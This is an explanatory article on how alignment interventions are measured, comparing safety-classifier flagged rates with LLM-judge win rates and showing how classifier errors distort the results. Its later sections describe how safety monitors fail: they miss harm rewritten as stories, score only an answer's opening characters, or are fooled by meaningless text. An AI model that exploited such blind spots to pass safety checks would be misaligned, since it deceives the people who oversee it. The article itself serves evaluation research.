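# Classifier scores and LLM-judge win rates as measures of alignment interventions

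## The two measurements and the three ways they differ

Large language models learn to write by imitating text, some of which is abusive or dangerous, so developers change a model after its initial training to make its behaviour safer or closer to what they want. A deliberate change of this kind is an alignment intervention, and the model before the change is the baseline model. To find out whether an intervention worked, researchers mostly rely on one of two numbers. The flagged rate is the share of a model's answers that a safety classifier marks as harmful. A safety classifier is a model trained to label a single answer as harmful or not. The win rate is the share of head-to-head comparisons in which an LLM judge picks the changed model's answer. An LLM judge is a general language model prompted to evaluate answers.

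Engineers who fine-tune a chat model to insult its users less often must then show that it is less toxic. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) rewrote toxic text to remove the toxicity but keep the meaning, fine-tuned four language models on the result, and tested them for toxicity, general language ability and accuracy on ordinary tasks. The last two tests were necessary because a model that gave only blank replies would pass any toxicity test.

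### Ways of changing a model

Fine-tuning on examples means training a model further on prompts paired with answers to imitate. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on 9,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful ones, and varied the replies to the harmful ones. Some models learned to give a stock refusal, while others learned to explain what was wrong with the particular request.

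Preference optimization trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, with the preferred answer in each pair labeled. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common form, makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the other, measuring the change against a frozen copy of the starting model.

Steering changes a model's activations, the intermediate values it computes while generating, without changing its weights. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2026) compared five steering methods, most of which follow a similar procedure. The researcher runs two contrasting sets of prompts through the model, records the activations, and takes the difference between the two averages as a direction $d$. During generation, the researcher either adds a multiple of $d$ to the activations, $v' = v + \alpha d$, or removes the part of the activations that lies along $d$.

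Weight editing calculates a change to the weights without the usual training run. *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised variant of DPO* (2024) compared the editing method ProFS with DPO and found similar reductions in toxicity, even though ProFS used 500 examples and DPO used 2,000.

These labels overlap. In *MetaSteer*, Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026) call their method steering, but they learn it with DPO and apply it through small add-on matrices that modify the attention weights. This hardly matters for measurement, because the flagged rate and the win rate need only the text that the models write. Researchers can therefore use them to compare interventions that have nothing else in common.

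### From prompts to a flagged rate

The engineers with the rude chat model start with a set of prompts likely to draw out bad behaviour. The model answers each one, the classifier labels each answer, and the flagged rate is a simple fraction:

$$\text{flagged rate} = \frac{\text{number of answers labelled harmful}}{\text{number of answers}}$$

*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) describes a typical version. It gives each of the 520 harmful requests in the AdvBench test set, together with the model's answer, to Llama-Guard-3-8B, a safety classifier from Meta. An answer counts as unsafe if the classifier detects a violation in any of its categories, such as violence, harassment or fraud. Papers often call the share of unsafe answers the attack success rate.

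To measure an intervention, engineers run the classifier on answers from both the baseline model and the changed one. If it flags 90 of 520 answers before fine-tuning and 30 after, the flagged rate has fallen from 17.3% to 5.8%.

Small choices in the measurement procedure can change the result substantially. Some classifiers return a score instead of a label, so researchers must choose a cut-off; *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026) counts an output as toxic when its score passes 50%. The result also depends on the number of attempts. *Mood Matters* (2026) gives the model ten tries at each harmful prompt and counts the prompt as a failure if any of the answers is harmful. A model that gives a harmful answer 5% of the time, independently on each try, would show a rate of 5% on single attempts and about 40% under the ten-try rule. The classifier also makes mistakes, which researchers describe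 by its sensitivity (the share of harmful answers it flags) and its specificity (the share of harmless answers it does not flag).

### From prompts to a win rate

A win rate needs an opponent. This fixed opponent is the reference model, and for an intervention the natural choice is the baseline model. Both models answer every prompt. The judge then receives a prompt containing the user's request, the two answers and an instruction to name the better one or declare a tie. With ties counted as half, as is usual,

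$$\text{win rate} = \frac{\text{wins} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{ties}}{\text{comparisons}}$$

If the changed model wins 200 of 520 comparisons, ties 220 and loses 100, its win rate is 59.6%, counting each tie as half a win. A win rate of 50% means the judge had no overall preference.

LLM judges have known weaknesses, including position bias and length bias. Position bias is a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt, and length bias is a tendency to favour longer answers more than their content justifies. To address position bias, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, ran every comparison twice, swapping the order of the answers the second time. They counted a win only when the same answer won both times, and otherwise recorded a tie.

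### Instrument, format and question

The choice between these pipelines, which people tend to describe as "classifier or judge", combines three separate decisions: what kind of model scores the answers, whether it scores them one at a time or in pairs, and what it has to decide about them.

The instrument is either a trained classifier or a prompted LLM, and the two differ in where the criterion comes from. A trained classifier learns its criterion for harm from labelled examples and must be retrained to change it, whereas a researcher can change a prompted LLM's criterion by rewriting a sentence in the prompt. The classifier may now be a language model too. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) describes its version of Llama Guard as a Llama-3.1-8B model with further training on a standard list of hazards. As a result, the names for the two instruments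 overlap. *Mood Matters* has a paragraph headed "LLM-as-a-Judge" about WildGuard, which is a trained safety classifier, while *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026) uses GPT-4o as its judge and opens the prompt by telling it that it is a safety classifier.

The format is either pointwise, where the judge gives one answer a score or label, or pairwise, where it picks the better of two answers to the same prompt or calls a tie. Zheng and colleagues point out that pairwise judging scales poorly, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models (ten models make 45 pairs). Pointwise scoring avoids this growth, but they note that it may miss small differences and that its scores are likely to shift more when the judge model changes.

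The two measurements also differ in the question posed. "Is this answer harmful?" and "Which answer is better?" can lead to opposite verdicts, because a harmless answer can still be a poor one. A curt refusal is harmless whether the request is for bomb-making instructions or for how to kill a process on a computer. But the second refusal is over-refusal, the declining of a harmless request, and a judge of overall quality should mark it down. *Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning via Push-Pull Distributional Alignment* (2026) separates the two questions while holding the format constant: one prompt asks for a score from 1 to 5 for accuracy, relevance, completeness and clarity, and another asks only whether the answer is harmful, yes or no.

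Pairwise comparisons can also assess harm. *An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMS* (2026) uses two LLM judges to compare an original answer with a corrected one on one type of harm at a time. *SHARD* (2026) reports harmlessness and helpfulness separately, and its judge rated over 90% of the harmlessness comparisons as ties. In *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026), the judge weighs both qualities together, with instructions to put harmlessness first.

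Three decisions with two options each make eight combinations, and one paper, *BSO* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), covers four of them. *BSO* scores single answers with two trained models, a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm, and then prompts DeepSeek-V4, a general LLM, to judge helpfulness and harm too.

| Instrument and format | Is it harmful? | How good is it, or which is better? |
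|---|---|---|
| Trained model, one answer | Llama Guard's safe or unsafe label; a cost model's score | A reward model's score |
| Trained model, two answers | Uncommon, though comparing two cost scores gives such a verdict | A Vicuna-13B model that Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned on human votes |
| Prompted LLM, one answer | DeepSeek-V4 choosing "safe" or "unsafe", in Nguyen and colleagues | DeepSeek-V4 giving a helpfulness score from 1 to 10, in Nguyen and colleagues |
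| Prompted LLM, two answers | Comparison on one type of harm, in *An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMS* | GPT-4 naming the better of two chat answers, in Zheng and colleagues |

The standard flagged rate is in the top left of this table and the standard win rate is in the bottom right. They differ in all three respects, so a disagreement between them is not enough to show which difference caused it.

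Reward models are an awkward case. They score one answer at a time, like a classifier, but they learn from comparisons. The usual training assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that the probability of people preferring answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ for prompt $x$ depends on the gap between their rewards:

$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 50%, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. Since only the gap enters the formula, adding 5 to the reward of every answer would not change any prediction. A raw reward therefore has no natural zero, and a pointwise score of this kind is meaningful only relative to other scores. The cost model in *BSO*, by contrast, has a meaningful zero. Nguyen and colleagues count an answer as harmless when its cost is zero or below, which turns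 the cost model into a safety classifier.

The choice of cell mattered little in *BSO*, where the method that Nguyen and colleagues propose had the best balance of helpfulness and safety on their Llama model with both the trained scorers and DeepSeek-V4. It mattered more for Zhang and colleagues, who scored the same 520 answers per model in several ways. Llama Guard flagged 92.5% of answers from a model with no safety training and 44.6% of answers from a version fine-tuned on stock refusals. They then had GPT-4o score the answers with StrongREJECT, a published rubric on which a refusal gets 0 and any other answer scores higher the more convincing and specific it is, up to 1. On that scale the model without safety training averaged 0.261 and the fine-tuned one 0.290, which is slightly worse.

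The scoring was pointwise throughout, but the instrument had changed and so, less obviously, had the property being measured. Llama Guard labels whether an answer is unsafe, whereas StrongREJECT measures how well it fulfils the harmful request. On another GPT-4o rubric, 224 of the untrained model's 520 answers counted as refusing, deflecting or failing to supply what the user had asked for. Llama Guard must have flagged at least 185 of those 224. The reversal is small, and the share of answers with usable harmful detail fell from 27.5% to 23.5%, so it would be rash to conclude that fine-tuning made the model more dangerous. But that improvement is modest compared with the drop in the flagged rate, which more than halved.

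### Where the two practices came from

Classifier scoring comes from research on detoxification. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) introduced 100,000 prompts for testing how readily language models produce toxic text and for comparing methods of preventing it. In *GLaM* (2021), for example, the model continues the opening of a sentence, and Perspective API, an online scoring service from Google's Jigsaw unit, returns the probability that people would find the continuation rude, disrespectful or likely to make them leave a conversation. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, call the service the de facto standard for automated toxicity measurement. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as its last day, after which nobody will be able to rerun the old measurements on new models. Work on detoxification continues with other classifiers,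 such as Detoxify, which *Projecting Out the Malice* (2026) uses to score answers to the same 2020 prompts.

People compared pairs of answers before LLM judges did. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, already reported both kinds of evidence. People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, and the InstructGPT models also produced less toxic text.

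Human comparisons are slow and expensive, so in 2023 Zheng and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could replace human raters. They wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions on subjects from writing to mathematics, and ran Chatbot Arena, a website where users ask two anonymous models a question and vote for the better answer. The site collected around 30,000 votes in its first month. On MT-Bench, 58 expert raters, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes.

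GPT-4 agreed with the human raters more than 80% of the time, about as often as the raters agreed with each other. This result greatly helped LLM judges gain acceptance, but it has two limits. The first is that it counts only votes where both sides picked a winner. On those votes, GPT-4 matched the experts 85% of the time and the experts matched each other 81% of the time; with ties and inconsistent verdicts included, the figures drop to 66% and 63%. GPT-4 still does as well as a second human, but on a task where humans often disagree. The second limit matters more for alignment interventions. Zheng and colleagues write that their study "emphasizes helpfulness but largely neglects safety". They expected the method to extend to harmlessness with a different prompt but did not test this, so the 80% figure is not evidence that a judge can tell which of two answers is more harmful.

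Both practices are in current use. Siu and colleagues use Llama Guard 4 to label their steered models' answers to harmful prompts, and *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) reports win rates and single-answer scores in the same table. Its proposed method has a harmlessness win rate of 82.1% and an average cost of −3.03 (lower is less harmful), compared with 76.5% and −2.97 for an established method, Safe RLHF. Both measures rank the two other methods lower, and in the same order. The helpfulness win rates and reward scores also agree with each other on the ranking of all four methods. In that table, at least, single-answer scores and win rates agree when they measure the same property.

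## What a classifier score estimates

If a chat model's flagged rate falls from 17.3% to 5.8% after fine-tuning, one classifier is applying one label less often. Concluding that the model now does less harm requires several assumptions, and a successful intervention can itself make some of them false.

### Three summaries of the same scores

When a safety classifier returns a score between 0 and 1 for each answer, researchers condense thousands of scores into a single figure in three main ways. They count the answers that pass a threshold, which gives the flagged rate. They average the scores. Or they sample several answers to each prompt, keep the worst, and average those. Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen (2026), in *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models*, list versions of all three among the metrics in use. If $s_{ij}$ is the score of answer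 $j$ to prompt $i$, with $n$ prompts and $K$ answers to each, then

$$\text{mean score} = \frac{1}{nK}\sum_{i,j} s_{ij}, \qquad \text{expected maximum} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \max_j s_{ij}$$

Research on toxicity often pairs the expected maximum with the "toxicity probability", the share of prompts for which at least one continuation scores above 0.5. *Detoxification for LLM* computes both from 25 short continuations per prompt. Its method cut the toxicity probability of GPT2-XL, an older OpenAI model, from 0.42 to 0.18 and the expected maximum from 0.43 to 0.20. Repeated tries raise the toxicity probability, as with the ten-try rule in *Mood Matters*. A 2.2% chance per continuation would be enough to produce the 0.42, so that figure does not mean that 42% of the model's text was toxic.

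Worst-of-several figures can also change when the ordinary flagged rate does not. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) sampled answers from Llama 2 chat models to 100 harmful prompts under 49 sampling settings. The rate of harmful answers on a single try stayed near 20% in all but the most random settings, but the share of prompts with at least one harmful answer in 49 tries rose steadily with randomness. More random sampling lowered the chance of a harmful answer on many prompts but raised it from almost zero to slightly above zero on others, and even a small chance can produce a harmful answer over 49 tries. False alarms accumulate in the same way. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless continuations, independently each time, a model that never writes anything toxic will have a toxicity probability of about 22% over 25 tries.

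A different problem with the mean score is that its unit is unclear. A mean of 0.2 could come from a model whose answers all score 0.2, or from one where a fifth of the answers score 1 and the rest score 0. The mean is also not a harm rate, even when the scores look like probabilities. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw normalized Perspective API's scores against a dataset that was half toxic and half not. If a score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of toxicity in such a dataset, the odds are 9 to 1. For a model that writes one toxic answer in a hundred, the same evidence gives odds of 9 to 99, or a chance of about 8%.

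The flagged rate, computed from one answer per prompt at a fixed threshold, is the easiest of the three to connect to a quantity people care about, the share of answers that are actually harmful.

### From a lower flagged rate to a safer model

The inference from a lower flagged rate to a safer model has four premises:

1. The classifier makes errors at the same rates on the changed model's answers as on the baseline model's.
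2. The classifier covers the kind of harm in question.
3. The test prompts represent the requests that the model will get in use.
4. The changed model still gives real answers.

Poor prompts are harder to notice than a classifier that detects only insults and misses instructions for fraud, or a model that scores well by giving blank replies. Chouldechova and colleagues read 160 "harmful" prompts from an earlier study of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. That study reported that models complied with between 31% and 52% of the prompts without a jailbreak, which would suggest that the models were very unsafe. But one prompt asked for tips on using adult dating apps, and another asked how adult websites' subscriptions work. Of the ten prompts about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues judged that only one would clearly break OpenAI's policy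 if a model complied. An intervention that lowered the score on such a set might only have made the model less helpful.

The premise about error rates is the hardest of the four to check, because nothing in the classifier's output shows whether it holds. A before-and-after comparison also depends mostly on this premise, as simple algebra shows.

### How errors enter the flagged rate

Let $p$ be the true share of harmful answers, and let $Se$ and $Sp$ be the classifier's sensitivity and specificity. Flags come from two places. Harmful answers contribute $p \cdot Se$, and harmless answers, which make up $1-p$ of the total, contribute false alarms at the rate $1-Sp$. The observed flagged rate $q$ is therefore

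$$q = p\,Se + (1-p)(1-Sp)$$

Collecting the terms in $p$ gives $q = (1-Sp) + p\,(Se+Sp-1)$, which is a straight line in $p$. It starts at $1-Sp$, the flagged rate of a perfectly harmless model, and its slope is $Se+Sp-1$, known as Youden's $J$. $J$ is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for one that flags harmful and harmless answers equally often, in which case the flagged rate contains no information about harm.

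If the error rates are the same before and after an intervention, subtracting one flagged rate from the other removes the starting point:

$$q_{\text{before}} - q_{\text{after}} = J\,(p_{\text{before}} - p_{\text{after}})$$

So for any classifier better than chance, a lower flagged rate means less harm, apart from sampling noise. This is the best argument for comparing flagged rates, and it does not require an accurate classifier. But the change in the flagged rate misstates the size of the improvement. With sensitivity and specificity both at 0.95, halving true harm from 10% to 5% lowers the flagged rate from 14% to 9.5%, a reduction of only about a third.

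Solving the line for $p$ recovers the true rate:

$$p = \frac{q + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}$$

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on screening for disease. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a health study in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3%, tested positive on a rapid HIV test. In a separate validation study, the test had a sensitivity of 0.941 and a specificity of 0.969. Most people would call that accurate, but the corrected prevalence is 2.4%, less than half the uncorrected rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes the same correction for LLM judges' verdicts.

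The accuracy of the correction depends on the accuracy of the error rates used in it. The specificity in the HIV example is based on 32 uninfected people, one of whom tested positive, and largely for that reason the corrected 2.4% has a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. With less data, the estimated false-alarm rate can exceed the observed rate, which makes the numerator, and therefore the estimate, negative. This happened in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), which used an LLM judge to detect recommendations of items that were not in a catalogue. For one catalogue, there were only three labels for estimating specificity, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

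### When the intervention changes the errors

A classifier's sensitivity and specificity depend on the text it is applied to, and an alignment intervention is meant to change that text. Suppose engineers edit a model so that it answers sensitive questions more cautiously. The edited model produces half as many harmful answers, but its harmless answers more often name the danger they are warning about, and the classifier mistakes some of these for harmful answers. Sensitivity stays at 0.95 while specificity drops from 0.95 to 0.90. For 10,000 answers from each model, the counts are as follows.

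| | Baseline model | Edited model |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 1,000 | 500 |
| Harmful answers flagged | 950 | 475 |
| Harmless answers | 9,000 | 9,500 |
| Harmless answers flagged | 450 | 950 |
| Flagged rate | 14% | 14.25% |

The score rose even though harm halved. A drop in specificity of just under five points would cancel the whole improvement, because harmless answers outnumber harmful ones, and wrongly flagging a slightly larger share of them adds many flags.

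The Rogan–Gladen correction fixes this only if the error rates entered are correct for the model being scored. With the edited model's own specificity of 0.90, it gives $0.0425/0.85 = 5\%$, the true figure. An engineer who had measured the error rates only on the baseline model would enter a specificity of 0.95, get 10.3%, and report an increase in harm that looked rigorous because it had been corrected. Edwards and colleagues therefore advise estimating sensitivity and specificity separately in each group unless there is reason to believe they are the same.

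A change in the classifier's error rates can also make an intervention look more effective than it is. If the intervention had left harm at 10% but made the harmful answers more polite, so that sensitivity fell to 0.60, the flagged rate would have dropped from 14% to 10.5%.

These numbers are invented, and their practical relevance depends on how much a judge's error rates vary between systems. Chouldechova and colleagues construct a case in which two systems each produce harmful answers half the time and a judge is 80% accurate on both, yet the expected scores are 46% and 60%. Sensitivity of 0.76 and specificity of 0.84 for the first system, and 0.90 and 0.70 for the second, would produce these scores, so equal accuracy does not ensure that equally harmful systems score the same. They also cite a real case from earlier work on jailbreaks, in which a rule-based judge and a GPT-4 judge both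 frequently marked the distinctive safe behavior of Anthropic's Claude 2.1 as harmful. Such false alarms were rare for other models.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) provides the most direct test, although it concerns correct answers instead of harmful ones. Two LLM judges marked answers to exam questions by two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate in biology according to the answer key, but the judges' raw marks put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind. Applying the Rogan–Gladen correction with a single set of error rates for both models widened the gap to 33.0 and 21.8 points, still in the wrong direction. Both judges were much worse at marking Gemma's answers, with $J$ at 0.09 and 0.18, against 0.38 and 0.53 for Qwen. Since the correction divides by $J$, it magnifies any mismatch in error rates when $J$ is small.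 Using separate error rates for each model removed the confident wrong answer, but the resulting estimates were very imprecise. For one judge, the 95% interval ran from 63.5 points behind to 52.8 points ahead.

The judges did better in mathematics, and the difference in $J$ between the models was small enough that it could have been due to chance. Gemma's true lead was 0.3 points, but the shared correction put it 8.9 and 5.7 points behind. Fiedler recommends reporting $J$ for each model and the difference between the models as warning signs, not as proof that the comparison is sound.

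Two unrelated models probably differ more than one model before and after light fine-tuning, so this is a harsh test of the premise. But Fiedler's comparison did not involve a deliberate change to how a model writes about a particular subject. A safety intervention changes how a model responds to dangerous requests, and the classifier has to be consistent on those responses.

Replacing the classifier can change the error rates even when the text stays the same. Hartmann and colleagues report that when researchers rescored the prompts in *RealToxicityPrompts* with a later version of Perspective API, which Jigsaw had retrained without a version number, about 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way. The number labelled toxic fell by a net 49%. The new version also changed the ranking of 37 models on a public toxicity benchmark. An engineer who compared a changed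 model's new score with a baseline score from an old paper could have found a large improvement when the model had not improved.

### Why most flags can be wrong after a successful intervention

A constant classifier still becomes less trustworthy, answer by answer, as harm becomes rarer. The relevant quantity is precision, the share of flagged answers that are truly harmful. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives the standard formula, under the medical name of positive predictive value:

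$$\text{precision} = \frac{p\,Se}{p\,Se + (1-p)(1-Sp)}$$

The denominator is the flagged rate. As $p$ shrinks, the true detections in the numerator shrink with it, but the false alarms do not, because there are slightly more harmless answers than before. For a classifier with sensitivity and specificity of 0.95:

| True harm | Flagged rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.0% | 68% |
| 5% | 9.5% | 50% |
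| 1% | 5.9% | 16% |
| 0.1% | 5.1% | 2% |

This prevalence effect explains a result that can look like a classifier failure. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) trained a language model with 1.4 billion parameters, small by today's standards, that continued text rather than answering questions. They tried three interventions, alone and in combination. The first removed toxic documents from the training data, keeping only 22% of all documents at its strictest setting. The second generated up to four continuations and returned the first that a separate classifier rated very safe, or the least toxic if none passed. The third, PPLM, steered the model's activations away from predicted toxicity.

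According to Perspective API's scores, the three interventions together reduced the share of non-toxic prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation in 25 from 44% to 1%, and the share of toxic prompts that did so from 87% to 8%. Welbl and colleagues then collected human ratings for 300 continuations from each version of the model, each rated by at least three people. They oversampled high-scoring continuations and weighted the results to compensate.

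Versions with lower average classifier scores also had lower average human toxicity ratings, in a largely steady relation. This supports using classifier averages to compare interventions, at least over a wide range of toxicity. People and the classifier disagreed about continuations that scored above 0.75. After strong detoxification, people judged most of these to be harmless, and the disagreement grew with the strength of the intervention. High-scoring texts from one heavily filtered version included a description of a citrus drink (0.89) and an advertisement for bass lessons (0.95).

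Low prevalence predicts this result. The interventions had removed most of the toxic text, so what still scored above the threshold was mostly false alarms. This could happen without the classifier getting any worse, but the study cannot rule out that it did, because people rated only a few of the rare high scorers. The version with all three interventions had only three continuations in the top band. The raters also disagreed fairly often, with an agreement score of 0.49 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

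In the baseline model, 4.1% of continuations scoring above 0.5 contained the word "gay", compared with 30.2% in the model with the strictest training filter. As a rough check, one of the researchers read 50 such continuations and judged about a third harmless, a third toxic and a third unclear. When almost no true harm remains, the flagged rate is close to its floor of $1-Sp$, and the easiest way to lower it further is to stop producing the harmless text that the classifier flags. Welbl and colleagues raise this possibility, and found that their filtered models had become worse at modelling text about marginalized groups.

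The floor also limits what small tests can detect. In the table above, cutting the harm rate from 1% to 0.1% lowers the flagged rate by less than a percentage point, which would be too small to distinguish from sampling noise on AdvBench's 520 prompts.

### Error rates measured against human labels

The actual values of sensitivity and specificity therefore matter, but few papers report them. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) measured both for one trained classifier and three LLM judges, using 596 model answers to harmful requests from HarmBench, a public safety benchmark. Three people labeled each answer, and Gao took the majority label as the truth. The classifier was HarmBench's own, and the judges were small open models with a short prompt asking whether the answer complied with the request.

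The classifier had a precision of 0.835 and a recall (sensitivity) of 0.974, so it missed very little harm but raised a fair number of false alarms. The LLM judges missed harm more often than they raised false alarms, with precision from 0.81 to 0.94 and recall from 0.06 to 0.65. Gao's figures imply that about 270 of the 596 answers (45%) were truly harmful, and we can use this to calculate each scorer's specificity and the flagged rate it would have reported.

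| Scorer | Sensitivity | Specificity (implied) | Flagged rate (implied) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.97 | 0.84 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini as judge | 0.65 | 0.87 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B as judge | 0.17 | 0.99 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B as judge | 0.06 | 0.99 | 3% |

So the same answers would appear in one paper with a flagged rate of 53% and in another with 3%. The comparison somewhat favors the classifier, because HarmBench assembled this set to validate it. It also puts LLM judges as a group at a disadvantage, since the three models have at most 8 billion parameters and Gao did not tune their prompts. A larger current model might do far better. Still, the result shows that LLM judges can have very different error rates, and that a low flagged rate may come from a judge that rarely flags anything.

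Gao suggests correcting the classifier's flagged rate by multiplying it by precision. On these 596 answers, that changes the estimate from 53% to 44%, close to the true rate of 45%. The product is the share of answers that are both flagged and harmful, so it omits the harmful answers the classifier missed, which were few here. A larger problem is that precision depends on prevalence, and almost half of these answers were harmful. If the same classifier, with the same sensitivity and specificity, scored a model whose true rate was 5%, it would flag about 20% of the answers. Multiplying by the precision measured here, 0.835, would give nearly 17%, more than three times the true rate. The Rogan–Gladen formula would give 5%.

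Even that formula is correct only if the error rates hold for the model under test. Gao's answers come from many models and attack methods, so the measured error rates are averages, and the rates for a particular baseline model or its fine-tuned version may be much higher or lower. Measuring those rates requires human labels on a sample of answers from both models.

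## What safety classifiers miss

Researchers who have no human labels for their own models' answers usually rely on the accuracy that a classifier's developers reported for other models' answers. That accuracy is a reasonable guide as long as the new answers resemble the old ones in the ways that affect the classifier's errors. An alignment intervention can make the answers differ in those ways, for instance by changing a model's tone or damaging its ability to write sentences.

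### Harm in an unfamiliar style

A classifier trained mostly on harmful examples written as plain instructions may miss the same content in a story. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested four classifiers on 100 human-labelled answers, half of them harmful. They had a language model rewrite each answer as a bulleted list, a news report and a story while keeping its meaning. New human labels on the rewritten answers matched the old ones at least 99% of the time, so the harmful answers were still harmful.

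The classifiers were less consistent. HarmBench's classifier missed 12% of the harmful answers in their original form and 36% when they were written as stories, so its false negative rate rose by 0.24. The last column of the table is calculated from the error rates and the even split between harmful and harmless answers.

| Classifier | Harmful answers missed, original → story | False alarms, original → story | Flagged rate, original → story |
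|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 12% → 36% | 22% → 14% | 55% → 39% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% → 70% | 10% → 4% | 30% → 17% |
| WildGuard | 2% → 12% | 12% → 6% | 55% → 47% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% → 2% | 12% → 18% | 54% → 58% |

An intervention that only made a model's writing more literary could therefore appear to cut harm by 16 percentage points on one classifier and increase it slightly on another. The sample is small, with each harmful answer worth two points, so Llama Guard's changes may be noise, but HarmBench's 12 extra misses are less likely to be. Other styles had smaller effects. The news style doubled HarmBench's miss rate to 24%, and bulleted lists made all four classifiers very slightly more accurate.

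Fine-tuning teaches a model the style of its training examples as well as their content. Few safety interventions turn answers into stories, but safety examples tend to contain more warnings and more explanation. Even length can affect a classifier's score. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Perspective API scored only the first 501 characters of a text, and its documentation did not mention the limit. A model that learned to open with a long paragraph of caution would have received a good score whatever came next.

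### Answers from unfamiliar models

As Fiedler found with exam answers, a judge's accuracy can also depend on which model wrote the text. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared the verdicts of four safety judges, including Llama Guard 3 and HarmBench's classifier, with 6,642 human labels. The labelled answers came from four open models, with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters, that the researchers had tried to provoke into harmful behaviour.

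To save labour, the researchers asked people to label only answers that another automated judge had already flagged. The study can therefore show how often a flagged answer is a false alarm (precision), but not how much harm goes unflagged (recall).

The researchers then balanced the labelled answers so that half were harmful and guessing would be right 50% of the time. The judges' average accuracy was below 60%, and it varied with the model that had written the answers. On plain harmful requests, HarmBench's classifier was right 45% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% of the time for a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. Some of this gap could be chance, since there were sometimes little more than 100 labelled answers for a given model and type of test. Changing the score above which an answer counts as harmful did not help much. For Llama 3.1 8B, the chance that one of the judges, JailJudge,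 scored a random harmful answer higher than a random harmless one was between 48% and 64%, depending on the test.

The title overstates how bad classifiers are in ordinary use. Most answers to harmful requests are clear refusals, which a classifier can usually label correctly, but the selection step removed nearly all of them. In Gao's test, HarmBench's classifier did far better on answers that its own developers had collected. After a successful intervention, though, the doubtful cases matter most, because most answers are clear refusals and the flagged rate depends on the rest. Suppose a classifier flags 20% of answers from each of two models, and 70% of the flags are correct for one model but only 40% for the other. The flagged rates are identical, but the classifier has correctly flagged 14% of the first model's answers and 8% of the second's.

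Adding more judges may not help, because agreement between judges was a poor sign of accuracy in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. For several harmful behaviours, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong. They may have learned the same mistakes from similar data.

None of the four models had undergone a safety intervention for the study. The researchers expect some interventions to make the problem worse, such as a defence that trains a model to answer dangerous requests with meaningless text.

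### Text that is not an answer

Meaningless text is harmless, but it is not evidence of good behaviour. A classifier with only two labels must label it safe or unsafe, and different classifiers give it different labels.

In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, researchers fine-tuned small models on ordinary tasks, including ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, and then asked them 1,840 safety questions. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model had learned the exam format so thoroughly that it often answered the safety questions with a single letter, and Llama Guard 3 labelled many of these letters unsafe. Llama Guard flagged 48.7% of the answers from the version that did best on the science questions, up from 27.0% before fine-tuning. The researchers conclude that Llama Guard had mistaken a loss of capability for a loss of safety.

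This error affects comparisons between interventions. The same study tested SafeLoRA, which adjusts the weight changes from fine-tuning to preserve a model's earlier safety training. At SafeLoRA's safest setting, the flagged rate for the Qwen model fell from 48.7% to 4.5%. But SafeLoRA also made the answers more coherent, so an unknown part of that drop came from the model answering in sentences again instead of single letters.

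Other classifiers treat broken text as safe. In *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) altered features inside several Gemma and Llama models and scored the output with both a small Llama Guard model and HarmBench's classifier, which checks whether an answer actually carries out the harmful request. Strong interventions produced incoherent text that Llama Guard flagged. In the smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, HarmBench's classifier did not confirm most of those flags. Agreement between the two classifiers fell to roughly chance, and the model's performance on reasoning problems collapsed. A researcher using only Llama Guard would have concluded that the model had become dangerous, when it had mostly stopped working. Relying only on HarmBench's classifier, a researcher could mistake a safety intervention that broke a model in this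 way for a success.

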